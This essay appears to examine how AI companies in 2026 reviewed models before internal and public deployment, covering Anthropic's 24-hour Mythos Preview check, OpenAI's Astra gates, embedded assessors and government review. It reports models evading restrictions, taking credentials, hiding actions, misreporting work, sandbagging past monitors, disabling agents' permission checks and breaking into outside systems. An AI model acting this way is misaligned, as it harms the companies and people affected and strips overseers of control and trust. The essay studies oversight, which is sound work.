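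In Carpenter's data, drugs that the FDA approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems, which is a reason not to require AI reviewers to finish by day 20. A minimum review time instead constrains executives, who may not decide before day 20, and lets reviewers ask for longer. The minimum would still become a deadline if nobody ever granted those requests.

Publishing the dates would be a more modest step and would not delay releases. A company could report when its reviewers learned of the release, when they received the final version, when the results were ready and when executives decided. It should already have most of these dates, and competitors would learn little from them once the model was out. Outsiders could then see whether a review of "20 days" had included the version people are using.

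## Early 2026: Anthropic tests a model before its own staff may use it

Most of the reviews described so far had to be finished before a public launch. In 2025 METR argued that this was the wrong deadline, as did Charlotte Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, another testing organisation. They pointed out that a model can do harm while only its developer's staff are using it. By the time testers start work on the launch version, the model may already have spent weeks writing the company's code and running its experiments.

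Anthropic acted on a similar worry in February 2026. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the company for the first time held a model back for 24 hours of tests before staff could use it in tools that act on its own systems.

### Harm before release

A model used inside an AI company has opportunities it would not have with an ordinary customer. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published with Mythos Preview, describes six ways a misaligned model (one that acts against its developer's intentions) could make a later catastrophe more likely. For example, it could deliberately do safety research badly, hide weaknesses in code, poison the training data of future models, or copy itself out of the company. It could do any of these before any customer used it. Anthropic judged the overall risk from Mythos Preview to be very low, but higher than for its earlier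 models.

Some models never reach a release deadline. In August 2026 Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2" that its staff used heavily for coding and other work, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company told Axios that it regularly trains exploratory versions it does not intend to release. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Claude Mythos 5, the company's best released model at the time. If Anthropic reviewed models only before release, it might never have reviewed this one.

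The reply is that companies find many faults through internal use. Staff give a model long and varied tasks that are hard to imitate in a test, and they know the systems well enough to notice odd behavior. Anthropic also needs their experience to judge what a model can do. Mythos Preview scored close to the maximum on many of the company's automated tests, so those tests revealed little about its limits. Anthropic therefore relied partly on reports from internal users, though it called this evidence "inherently subjective". The most important reason Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 gives for thinking that the model could not replace the company's researchers is that staff had used it extensively in their daily work.

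A company can act on both arguments by running a short review first and then closely monitoring how staff use the model. Whether this is safe depends on how much the short review can catch.

### The 24-hour review

Before Mythos Preview, Anthropic let staff use a new checkpoint as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready, including in agentic coding tools, where a model runs commands and edits files itself. Mythos Preview improved so much during training that Anthropic wanted some assurance it would not damage the company's systems from the inside.

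For 24 hours, only a small testing group had access to the model. A team of specialists in alignment, security and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) ran roughly a dozen quick assessments in parallel. In one, an automated auditor tried to draw out bad behaviour over many conversations. The team also ran a version of this audit while suppressing internal signs that the model recognised it was being tested. Other assessments tested whether the model could get around safeguards, whether it was hiding dangerous abilities, and how much reasoning it could do without writing it down.

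The team also gave the model a week's worth of real requests that staff had made to coding agents, and monitored what it did with them. The team then reviewed the model's recent behaviour in training. Security specialists tested whether the model would steal its own weights or the company's most important cryptographic keys.

The model refused to help with either theft, even under pressure. In one case it received a malicious instruction and told the user about it instead of following it. The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. Research leaders reviewed the recommendation before they lifted the block.

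Some other findings were less reassuring. The model was better than its predecessor at completing a hidden task without a monitor detecting it. It could also do more reasoning without writing it down, which makes misaligned plans harder to spot. And it sometimes misrepresented its work, for instance by reporting steps it had not taken or submitting proofs it had already identified as wrong. The team found these problems in one day, and they came up again in Anthropic's full assessment.

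Staff had to wait for this review before they could use the model. But if the team also had to write its recommendation within the 24 hours, it had very little time to interpret the results. Anthropic calls the exercise a "coarse go/no-go check".

### What the review missed

The most concerning behaviours appeared only after the review, when staff were using the model under monitoring. Early versions sometimes worked around restrictions, obtained credentials they were not supposed to have, made internal material public, or disrupted other people's work. In rare cases they tried to hide what they had done. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents during internal use. It is fairly confident that the model was trying to finish its tasks by unacceptable means, not pursuing a hidden goal, and it thinks the risk was manageable. But it admits it was "not aware of the level of risk" when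 it first gave the model to staff.

In a later retrospective, Anthropic identified several reasons for this. Its automated auditor has trouble imitating very long sessions, which is where the worst behaviour occurred. Keeping the testing group small made the review safer, but the model did fewer kinds of work than it would have across the whole company. The short window encouraged testers to concentrate on blatant failures. Anthropic also concluded that it should have tried the tests on an earlier checkpoint to fix any problems with them, as OpenAI's Preparedness team had done before GPT-4o.

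A few more days would have helped testers examine long sessions, since they can run only so many in 24 hours, but would have helped much less with finding the rarest behaviour. Anthropic's monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million transcripts from Claude Code, its coding tool. Even at a rate of exactly one in a million, a check of 100,000 transcripts has only about a 10% chance of including a cover-up. Anthropic generated tens or hundreds of thousands of targeted test transcripts in its whole alignment assessment of Mythos Preview. Testers can improve these odds by creating situations likely to prompt misbehaviour, but they have to know which situations would do so.

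The test results would also have falsely reassured a reviewer who asked only whether Mythos Preview misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model. When Anthropic tested only what the models chose to do, every version of Mythos Preview it had used seemed to pose less risk. Mythos Preview was reckless less often, but it was so capable that its rare reckless acts could do more damage.

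### Forty-two days of internal use

Staff got the first early version on 24 February, and Anthropic announced the model 42 days later, on 7 April. Some outside pilot users also received early versions, so the risk extended beyond the company's own systems. Anthropic changed the model's training at several points because of what it had seen. It found no clear cases of the final version covering up its actions, although that version still took reckless shortcuts when less was at stake.

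Anthropic's decision not to make Mythos Preview generally available also depended on more than the first day's tests. Testing showed that the model could find and exploit unknown security flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, so the company gave it only to a small number of partners for defensive security work.

| Stage | What it could catch | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tests and monitoring during training | Cheating on training tasks and signs of unusual ability | Unclear how the model would behave in real work |
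| 24-hour review | Blatant attempts at theft or sabotage, and skill at evading monitors | Few users and too few long sessions |
| Monitored internal use | Rare faults in long tasks on real systems | The model could do damage before anyone noticed |
| Assessment before release to partners | Whether further training had fixed known faults | Some slow tests used an earlier checkpoint |

The slow tests in the last row were mainly studies with people, such as biology experts trying to get dangerous help from the model. Anthropic ran them on an earlier checkpoint because they took longer. It compared that checkpoint with the later version on automated tests and concluded that their dangerous abilities were similar. That was reasonable because the studies measured knowledge and skill more than behaviour.

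The experience with Mythos Preview supports both sides of the argument about internal use. Staff found faults that the testers had missed, which made the model safer for customers. But Anthropic took a larger risk than it realised, and it wrote that this kind of surprise "sets a concerning precedent". It might have reduced the risk by expanding staff access in steps, for example by allowing long tasks on copies of its systems before allowing them on the real ones.

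Internal use is a safety measure only if the company notices what the model does. In the Alignment Risk Update, Anthropic admitted to errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It did not think they posed a significant safety risk with Mythos Preview, but said the same standard would be "insufficient for more capable future models". In a version corrected on 10 April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it had red-teamed one key component of its training-time monitoring, not the full system. Mowshowitz describes a later case in which a model had unintended internet access during an Anthropic evaluation and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic did not notice until events at OpenAI prompted it to review its old tests.

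### The policy that took effect the same day

Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also took effect on 24 February. It does not require any test before staff use a model, so the 24-hour review went beyond the policy. Its rules on internal deployment mostly cover what Anthropic must publish and when.

Under the policy, Anthropic must include an internally deployed model in its regular Risk Report if it determines that the model could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. This requirement always covers models used for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If Anthropic makes the determination between reports, it has 30 days from then to publish a discussion of how the model changes its risk analysis. The determination may come well after staff get the model. The next Risk Report must then explain how the company decided to deploy the model internally and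 whether the decision still looks reasonable. That explanation could help reviewers of later models, but it comes too late to affect the original decision.

The colleagues who criticise a Risk Report must not have drafted it. Their comments go with it to the executives who approve it, then to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If Google had followed such a rule with Bard in 2023, the executives above Jen Gennai would have received the reviewers' objections in full, whatever she changed in the summary. But Anthropic's reviewers have no guaranteed minimum time to comment and cannot block approval.

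Staff who report a breach of the policy can choose who receives the report, and the choices include at least one executive who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. A complaint about that officer must go to at least one board member. The company promises to protect people from retaliation and says no non-disparagement agreement will stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns. In March Anthropic published an update that also lets employees ask informally about possible violations.

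These channels are for reporting breaches of the policy. A tester who thought 24 hours was too short to test Mythos Preview could have told a manager, but would have had no breach to report, because the policy did not require the test.

Anthropic strengthened outside oversight in April by letting the trust request an external review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers. According to Mowshowitz, the trust did not request one for the August report. Internal scrutiny became somewhat looser. By version 3.4 of the policy, in force from 8 July, Anthropic no longer required internal reviewers to be separate from the people drafting the report. It also guaranteed an unredacted copy to at least 200 employees, rather than to all staff with regular security clearance. The others get a version with minimal redactions. Limiting access may protect secrets, but fewer people could then notice that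 something important is missing.

### Did the February Risk Report leave out a model?

Anthropic published its first *Risk Report* (2026) under the new policy on the day staff got access to Mythos Preview. The most capable model in the report was Claude Opus 4.6. After the system card came out in April, online commenters noticed that the dates matched and asked whether the report should have covered Mythos Preview too.

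Because of what it had seen during training, Anthropic held the model back for a day, which it had never done with any other model. In April it described Mythos Preview as significantly more capable than Opus 4.6. However, Anthropic could have been worried about the model without determining that it posed significant extra risks. The 24-hour review had just ended with a recommendation to go ahead, and the worst incidents had not happened yet. One commenter also pointed out that if Anthropic had wanted to keep the model out of the report, it could have waited until 25 February to give it to staff.

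Anthropic probably complied with the wording of its policy, because the policy left the determination to the company. It published its analysis of Mythos Preview on 7 April, which would meet the 30-day limit if it made the determination on or after 8 March, but the date of the determination is unclear. Still, a reader of the February report could reasonably have assumed that Opus 4.6 was the most capable model Anthropic's staff were using, although this was no longer true from that day.

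The commenters don't seem to have received a direct answer, but Anthropic later clarified the rule. Under version 3.4, each Risk Report has a coverage date no more than 30 days before publication, and Anthropic does not have to include a model that staff received after that date. Under this rule, Anthropic could have chosen a coverage date a few days before 24 February and left Mythos Preview out. Anthropic also now compares an internal model's risks with those of models it has already analysed, including internal ones, rather than only with those of its public models.

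Mowshowitz gives the August report's coverage date as 15 July, and Axios reported on its publication on 14 August, so Anthropic used the full 30 days. Mowshowitz remarks that this is now quite a long time in AI. Anthropic must separately publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model is significantly riskier. This partly fills the gap, but again the company decides when that period starts.

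### The Claude models that followed

In its account of the 24-hour review, Anthropic said the test was worthwhile and promised to repeat it for future models. It also planned more rehearsals and more tests inside the agentic tools its staff use. Later in the year, OpenAI introduced its own review before internal use.

It is harder to tell whether Anthropic kept its promise. The Mythos Preview card has a separate section on the assessment before internal deployment. The June card for Mythos 5 and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, from September, have no heading for such a review, though both have sections on what the company observed during internal use. A routine review might no longer need its own section, so the headings do not show whether Anthropic repeated the review, made it longer or dropped it.

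There is better evidence that the tests became more realistic. For Mythos 5, Anthropic used real sandboxes (isolated computer environments) and its own code in alignment audits, and the model seemed to have trouble distinguishing the audits from real work. This addresses one of the weaknesses of the February review. Even so, monitoring of early internal use showed that Mythos 5 got around restrictions to finish its tasks about as often as Mythos Preview had. In at least one case, several agents working on maths problems with shared computing resources used aggressive tactics against one another.

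Some problems with the tests took much longer than a day to find. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model has to speed up the training of a much smaller model. While evaluating Mythos 5, the company discovered that the results had varied with the type of processor used. It fixed the fault and reran the test on its recent models. Mythos Preview's score rose from a 42-fold speed-up to 61-fold, two months after Anthropic had published the lower figure. The error did not change the overall conclusion, partly because Anthropic no longer relied on this test to rule out dangerous ability.

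METR also tested Mythos 5 before release, using 38 of METR's hardest software tasks for a quick estimate. It thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. But the tasks were not hard enough to show the upper limit of the model's abilities, and METR said a more confident assessment would need more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic.

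Anthropic's internal monitoring of Mythos 5.1 again found rare cases of the model working around safety controls, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases, it started other agents with their permission checks switched off. These incidents made up less than 0.01% of monitored outputs, and all were attempts to complete the user's task. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain how its models behave.

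After those incidents, Anthropic said it was setting up a regular process for publishing, outside system cards, what it learns about its models' behaviour, with clear criteria for what it reports and when. If this covers internal use, outsiders could learn of incidents like those with Mythos Preview while staff are still using the model internally, instead of six weeks later when the company announces the model.

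## July to December 2026: new review gates and faster releases

In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. A longer review before release would not have prevented this. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the problem arose much earlier in development, so nobody testing a final checkpoint could have caught it.

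OpenAI also had trouble with internal use that summer, and after several incidents it paused its staff's use of a new model for long tasks. Staff turned the failures into new tests and found that a model that did better on them also behaved more safely in real use. The company concluded that a test before deployment is most useful when its tasks are as varied and as long as the ones the model will get in use. Anthropic had drawn a similar lesson from its 24-hour review in February. In the months after the pause, OpenAI added several points at which someone has to review a model before work on it can continue.

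### GPT-6 Astra, from warning to release

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, an upcoming model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reports that the company expanded its tests, slowed the model's development and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. Axios said this could be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its models because of hacking risks.

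"Critical" is the top level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. A model reaches it if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a broad goal. OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before it releases a model at the High level. At the Critical level, it also requires them during development, whether or not it plans to release the model, so a safety finding can hold up researchers as well as product leads.

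OpenAI slowed Astra because it could not show that the model was below the threshold. When the evidence is incomplete, this is a better burden of proof than the one placed on Thiokol's engineers, who had to prove that launching Challenger was dangerous.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August) and *Path to Astra* (1 September) supply most of the later dates.

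| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI announced or did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Said it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities |
| 18 August | Described stronger security, monitoring and alignment work |
| 28 August | Restarted a large training run it had paused |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards good enough for release |
| 3 September | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra |

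The training run that OpenAI restarted on 28 August was meant for future versions of Astra, not the version it released six days later. OpenAI had also paused some training for Astra itself, but only for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident.

Some of the testing could not have started much earlier. Astra got a perfect score on a public test of turning known flaws into attacks, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen the answers in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Testers can prepare the software for such a test in advance, but they have to add the flaws late, or the model may already know them. Astra did much better on the new test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two previously unknown flaws during it. In expert-led assessments, Astra also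 broke out of a hardened browser's protections and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

The launch came 27 days after the first public warning. Some reviewers must have had longer, because someone had to run the tests behind the warning before it was issued. The interval is much longer than the week that testers had with GPT-4o, but it is not a measure of testing time. OpenAI did not say in either of its September statements when reviewers got the final checkpoint, when their results were ready, when the Safety Advisory Group made its recommendation, or when leaders decided.

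The two days between the announcement of the Critical rating and the launch are weak evidence of a rushed review, because both the rating and the leaders' decision may predate the announcement on 1 September. The timing of the red teaming is a better reason for concern. OpenAI wrote on 1 September that it was still performing a new wave of red teaming. Its *Safety overview* (2026), dated 3 September, describes new rounds of automated red teaming in the past tense. If these were the same rounds, reviewers had at most two days to interpret the last results, and OpenAI had announced its conclusion without them. The rounds may only have been a final check on safeguards that earlier tests had covered well. OpenAI also limited the damage a missed problem could do by first giving Astra's advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

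### A test that can keep a model from staff

With Astra, OpenAI introduced what it calls "a blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use". An alignment evaluation tests whether a model does what its developer intends, and "blocking" means that staff cannot use the model until it passes. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, describes the process in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) as a mandatory gate before "broader internal deployment". The word "broader" suggests that a smaller group can use the model first, since someone has to test it.

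Most of the details come from OpenAI's November account of how it manages frontier risk, which the Japanese news article *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) summarises at length. Some tests check for particular failures, such as getting around a security restriction. Others replay records of work that staff did with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to see how the new model tends to behave. OpenAI also tests how easily people can monitor the model, since cheating is easier to catch when a model writes down its intention to cheat.

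The gate matters because a model gains more access after passing it. During research, OpenAI confines a model to isolated computers. Once staff use it for real work, the model can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk and adds other protections at the same point. It applies the public version's filters against cyberattacks and biological weapons, monitors everything the model does, and by default requires Codex users to run a program that sends risky actions back for review.

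Astra did well on the published tests. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, it received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also set traps in tasks like those from the July evaluation to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its work. GPT-5.6 Sol, run without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of these tests. Astra never did. OpenAI did not say how many of these tests it ran, and no attacks in 1,000 tests would be much stronger evidence than none in 20.

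OpenAI's tests of Astra raise doubts about the review gate itself. When OpenAI told the model to do badly on an evaluation, it could do so without the monitors noticing. It could also sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage, and it was less likely than its predecessor to write down incriminating reasoning. A model with these abilities could in principle behave well during a test and differently at work, and giving reviewers another week with the same tests would not solve this problem. OpenAI replies that the model did this mainly under instruction, that it breaks safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and that there is no sign of hidden messages in its reasoning. OpenAI also accepts that it needs ways to check a model's alignment beyond reading its reasoning.

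OpenAI's gate is hard to compare with Anthropic's 24-hour review because neither Lehane nor the safety overview specifies how long OpenAI's evaluation lasts, what score a model needs, or who, if anyone, can grant an exception. Reviewers would probably care most about the exceptions, because if executives can waive the test, they can release a model that hasn't passed it.

### Safety cases and the move from one stage to the next

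OpenAI's controls failed again on 20 September, though with less harm. An agent in training used a configuration fault to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work did not stop for two and a half hours. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It has since built a central control that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

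On 28 September, during that pause, OpenAI published its guidelines on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of incidents in which a model misbehaves. OpenAI wants documentation before any frontier training run continues, but this need not yet amount to a full safety case. It treats a full case as an "aspirational north star", because each new level of ability brings behaviour harder to predict than that of an aircraft or a nuclear plant. At the time, the company was still working on a framework to turn these practices into rules.

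Even modest documentation would help reviewers. When a research lead has to write down why a run is safe, colleagues learn that the run exists, and the lead takes on the burden of proof. The risk is that the people who most want to continue also write the argument for continuing. That argument can be thorough and still wrong, as with the analyses of the shuttle's damaged seals. Reviewers need time to look for what a safety case leaves out.

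By November, OpenAI required a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before a model could move from research to staff use, and another before external release. If the evidence is insufficient, the company may stop training or postpone the release. Before a release, it runs more tests, attacks the safeguards with automated tools, and reviews the alerts from internal use. The most capable models also get outside testing.

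A gate of this kind is the most reliable form of notice, because staff cannot get the model without a review. It does less to give reviewers enough time, because they could still hear on a Friday that everyone expects an answer by Monday.

According to the Japanese summary, the Safety Advisory Group "may" examine the decision at each stage, so it does not necessarily see every model. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process. Any OpenAI employee can propose that the company publish an incident, and the Safety Advisory Group now also settles disagreements about whether to do so.

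eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that Anthropic and Meta have also revealed cases in which models reached real organisations during evaluations. Outsiders learn from these disclosures that a control failed, but not when the company's reviewers first got the model.

### How many reviews run at once

New gates make more work for reviewers just as companies are releasing models faster. Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, and the independent tester Artificial Analysis reported that it was the company's fourth model in seven weeks. Little's law, a simple result from the mathematics of queues, gives a rough idea of what such a pace means for the people doing the reviews:

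reviews in progress = release rate × review length

The law applies to long-run averages. Suppose a company keeps releasing four models every 49 days and each review takes 28 calendar days, equivalent to the 20 business days in the European Code's example. The average number of reviews in progress is then 4 ÷ 49 × 28, or about 2.3.

| Length of each review | Average number in progress |
|---|---|
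| 7 days | 0.6 |
| 14 days | 1.1 |
| 28 days | 2.3 |
| 42 days | 3.4 |

Managers can also use the formula to work out how long each review can take. A team that can handle only one review at a time has to finish each in 12 days on average, or the models will pile up. Two such teams could spend 24 days on each. If the company wants 28-day reviews at this pace, it needs a third team or a way to share work between reviews. If executives speed up releases without hiring more reviewers, reviews will get shorter even if nobody orders it.

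This is an illustration, not an estimate of Google's workload. The length of Google's reviews is not public, and closely related models can share tests, so four releases may need much less than four times the work of one. Four releases are also too few to establish a reliable rate. If the seven weeks run from the first release to the fourth, they contain three gaps between releases, and the answer falls from 2.3 to 1.7. The average also doesn't show whether releases are bunched together. Two models that arrive in the same week need the same biologists on the same days, even if the team has nothing to do a month later.

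A short gate before internal use adds little to the average number of reviews in progress. If staff received ten new checkpoints in those seven weeks and each needed a two-day review, that number would rise by only 0.4. But reviewers get little warning, because nobody knows exactly when training will produce a promising checkpoint, and these reviews take people away from launches whose dates are already fixed. The reviews also cover models that will never reach customers, so counting public releases understates the work.

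Automated tests can do part of this work. It is harder to add senior staff who decide whether an odd result matters, and every model close to a danger threshold needs their attention.

### The US government's review

In June 2026 President Donald Trump signed an order inviting companies to show their most capable models to the government before release. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that national security agencies could get early access to the models with the strongest hacking abilities, but could not approve or block a launch. Dent's *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release* (2026) reports that OpenAI promised to comply.

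The 30 days in that headline may be a maximum, a target or a period that the final framework changed. Two months later, when officials briefed selected companies on the detailed framework, the length of the review was still an open question, Axios reported. Companies also did not know who would examine the models. The White House said on 3 August that the framework was final, but *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that it did not disclose the document, the measures that testers would use or a starting date. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* later reported that the framework was still unpublished.

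A 30-day review of Astra would have had to begin by 4 August, the day after the White House finished the framework, to end by the model's launch on 3 September. OpenAI told the government that it planned to delay the model, but it is unclear whether officials tested it and, if so, for how long.

The government has influence even without a veto. In late June it asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages, with access approved customer by customer because of security concerns, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). Such a request could greatly help an internal reviewer who wants a delay. A fixed government window could also protect the company's own review, since executives who have to wait for officials lose little by waiting for their staff too. But the same staff will often have to prepare the model and answer the officials' questions.

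Several governments can also need the same weeks for their reviews. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September the White House wanted American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before Britain's AI Security Institute tested them. If the American review took 30 days and the company released the model the day it ended, the British testers would have no time before the release. They could still test the model afterwards, as METR and Apollo Research did with GPT-4o, but too late to affect the release decision.

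### Assessors inside OpenAI

OpenAI's review gates depend on its own staff and records, and outsiders mostly have to rely on the company's account of how they work. On 12 September Altman promised to change this by giving independent evaluators "employee-like access", after Anthropic made a similar pledge. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, names four organisations that will take part in a trial.

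| Assessor | What it will examine |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, including failures that its tests missed |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's alignment tests detect problems such as deception |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers |

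The assessors get far more access than outside testers usually do. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo will see training checkpoints, evaluation results and behaviour that the monitors flagged. METR can choose its own priorities within its assigned training run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project, starting in early December, that covers a few models and their private reasoning, some of OpenAI's unpublished tests, and safety-case documentation. OpenAI pays for Transluce's computing costs and provides equipment and workspace, but does not otherwise pay Transluce.

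The rules for talking to employees are much tighter. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a claim, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the findings, according to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

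Suppose a tester tells Apollo that she had only one day to read the results before a launch. Apollo could publish this if dated records confirmed it, and such records probably exist. It would be harder to confirm that her manager had discouraged her from asking for more time, because such pressure often leaves no record. She might also choose not to speak if the company had to be told about the conversation first.

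OpenAI has some reason for the rule. Employees repeat rumours and misunderstand projects they don't work on, so an assessor who published every complaint would soon publish a false one. But a right to reply would address much of this problem without letting the company decide whether the public hears the complaint.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's Slack. Slack would be a nearly ideal source for studying how news of a launch reaches reviewers, because OpenAI's staff do most of their work there and the messages are dated. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety staff whom OpenAI had fired, called Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise". He may have a grievance, but he was the technical contact for two outside groups that investigated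 the July break-in, so he knows the subject well.

OpenAI answered that there are no standards yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and there is a process for getting a company statement about things they hear informally. Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It will publish which requests OpenAI declined, and hopes to agree on a fuller assessment in early 2027.

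GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September, recommends continuous assessments, detailed reports at least every quarter, and a clear way to escalate concerns. Projects of six weeks and four months are not continuous, but OpenAI offers a way to escalate. Transluce must first raise a dispute with its contact at OpenAI. It can then escalate to executives and the board's Safety and Security Committee, and go to the committee directly if that is not enough. The committee will also receive Transluce's unredacted findings. This could be the most valuable part of the arrangement, because the committee can delay a release and will hear some of what testers find from people who do not report to management.

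None of the four projects is mainly about whether OpenAI's reviewers get enough notice or time. Apollo comes closest because it will examine evaluations and internal deployment. When it asks what testers found, it may also learn when they received the model.

### What employees told Axios

Eight days after OpenAI announced the assessors, Mills (2026) reported in *AI employees sound alarm* a more basic disagreement inside OpenAI and Anthropic over whether their most powerful unreleased models could be made safe to release. More than two dozen sources familiar with the debates told Axios that many employees no longer believed they could. Some thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted to stop training new models entirely. Researchers with direct knowledge of the risks said they feared executives would choose profit over safety, and several employees thought executives had lost touch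 with how serious the dangers were.

Two dozen sources are a lot for a story of this kind, though "familiar with" covers both people who reviewed a model and people who only heard about it. The sources mostly described a fear about future decisions. The report does not show that executives had overruled reviewers or hidden a launch from them.

These employees already believe such a model is dangerous because nobody can yet control it, whereas testers of GPT-4o and o3 complained that they did not have enough time to find out whether a model was dangerous. If the employees are right, neither another month of testing nor earlier notice would resolve their concern. They would need the authority to stop a release, or executives who agree with them.

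OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. OpenAI did delay Astra, which is some evidence for this, but launched it weeks later. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and pointed to a recent model whose early training it had delayed to improve security. Both replies describe what the companies are willing to do, which is hard for outsiders to check until a safety finding gives a company reason to hold back a valuable launch.

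Some of the people who spoke to Axios would rather keep the strongest models inside the companies and sell only limited products based on them. The models that worry these people most would then never go through a review before external release. Anthropic's spokesperson made a related point, that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The main test would be the one before staff use, and the public would have little way to judge it. For example, Transluce will examine at least one internal-only model at OpenAI, but its agreement bars it from publishing the results.
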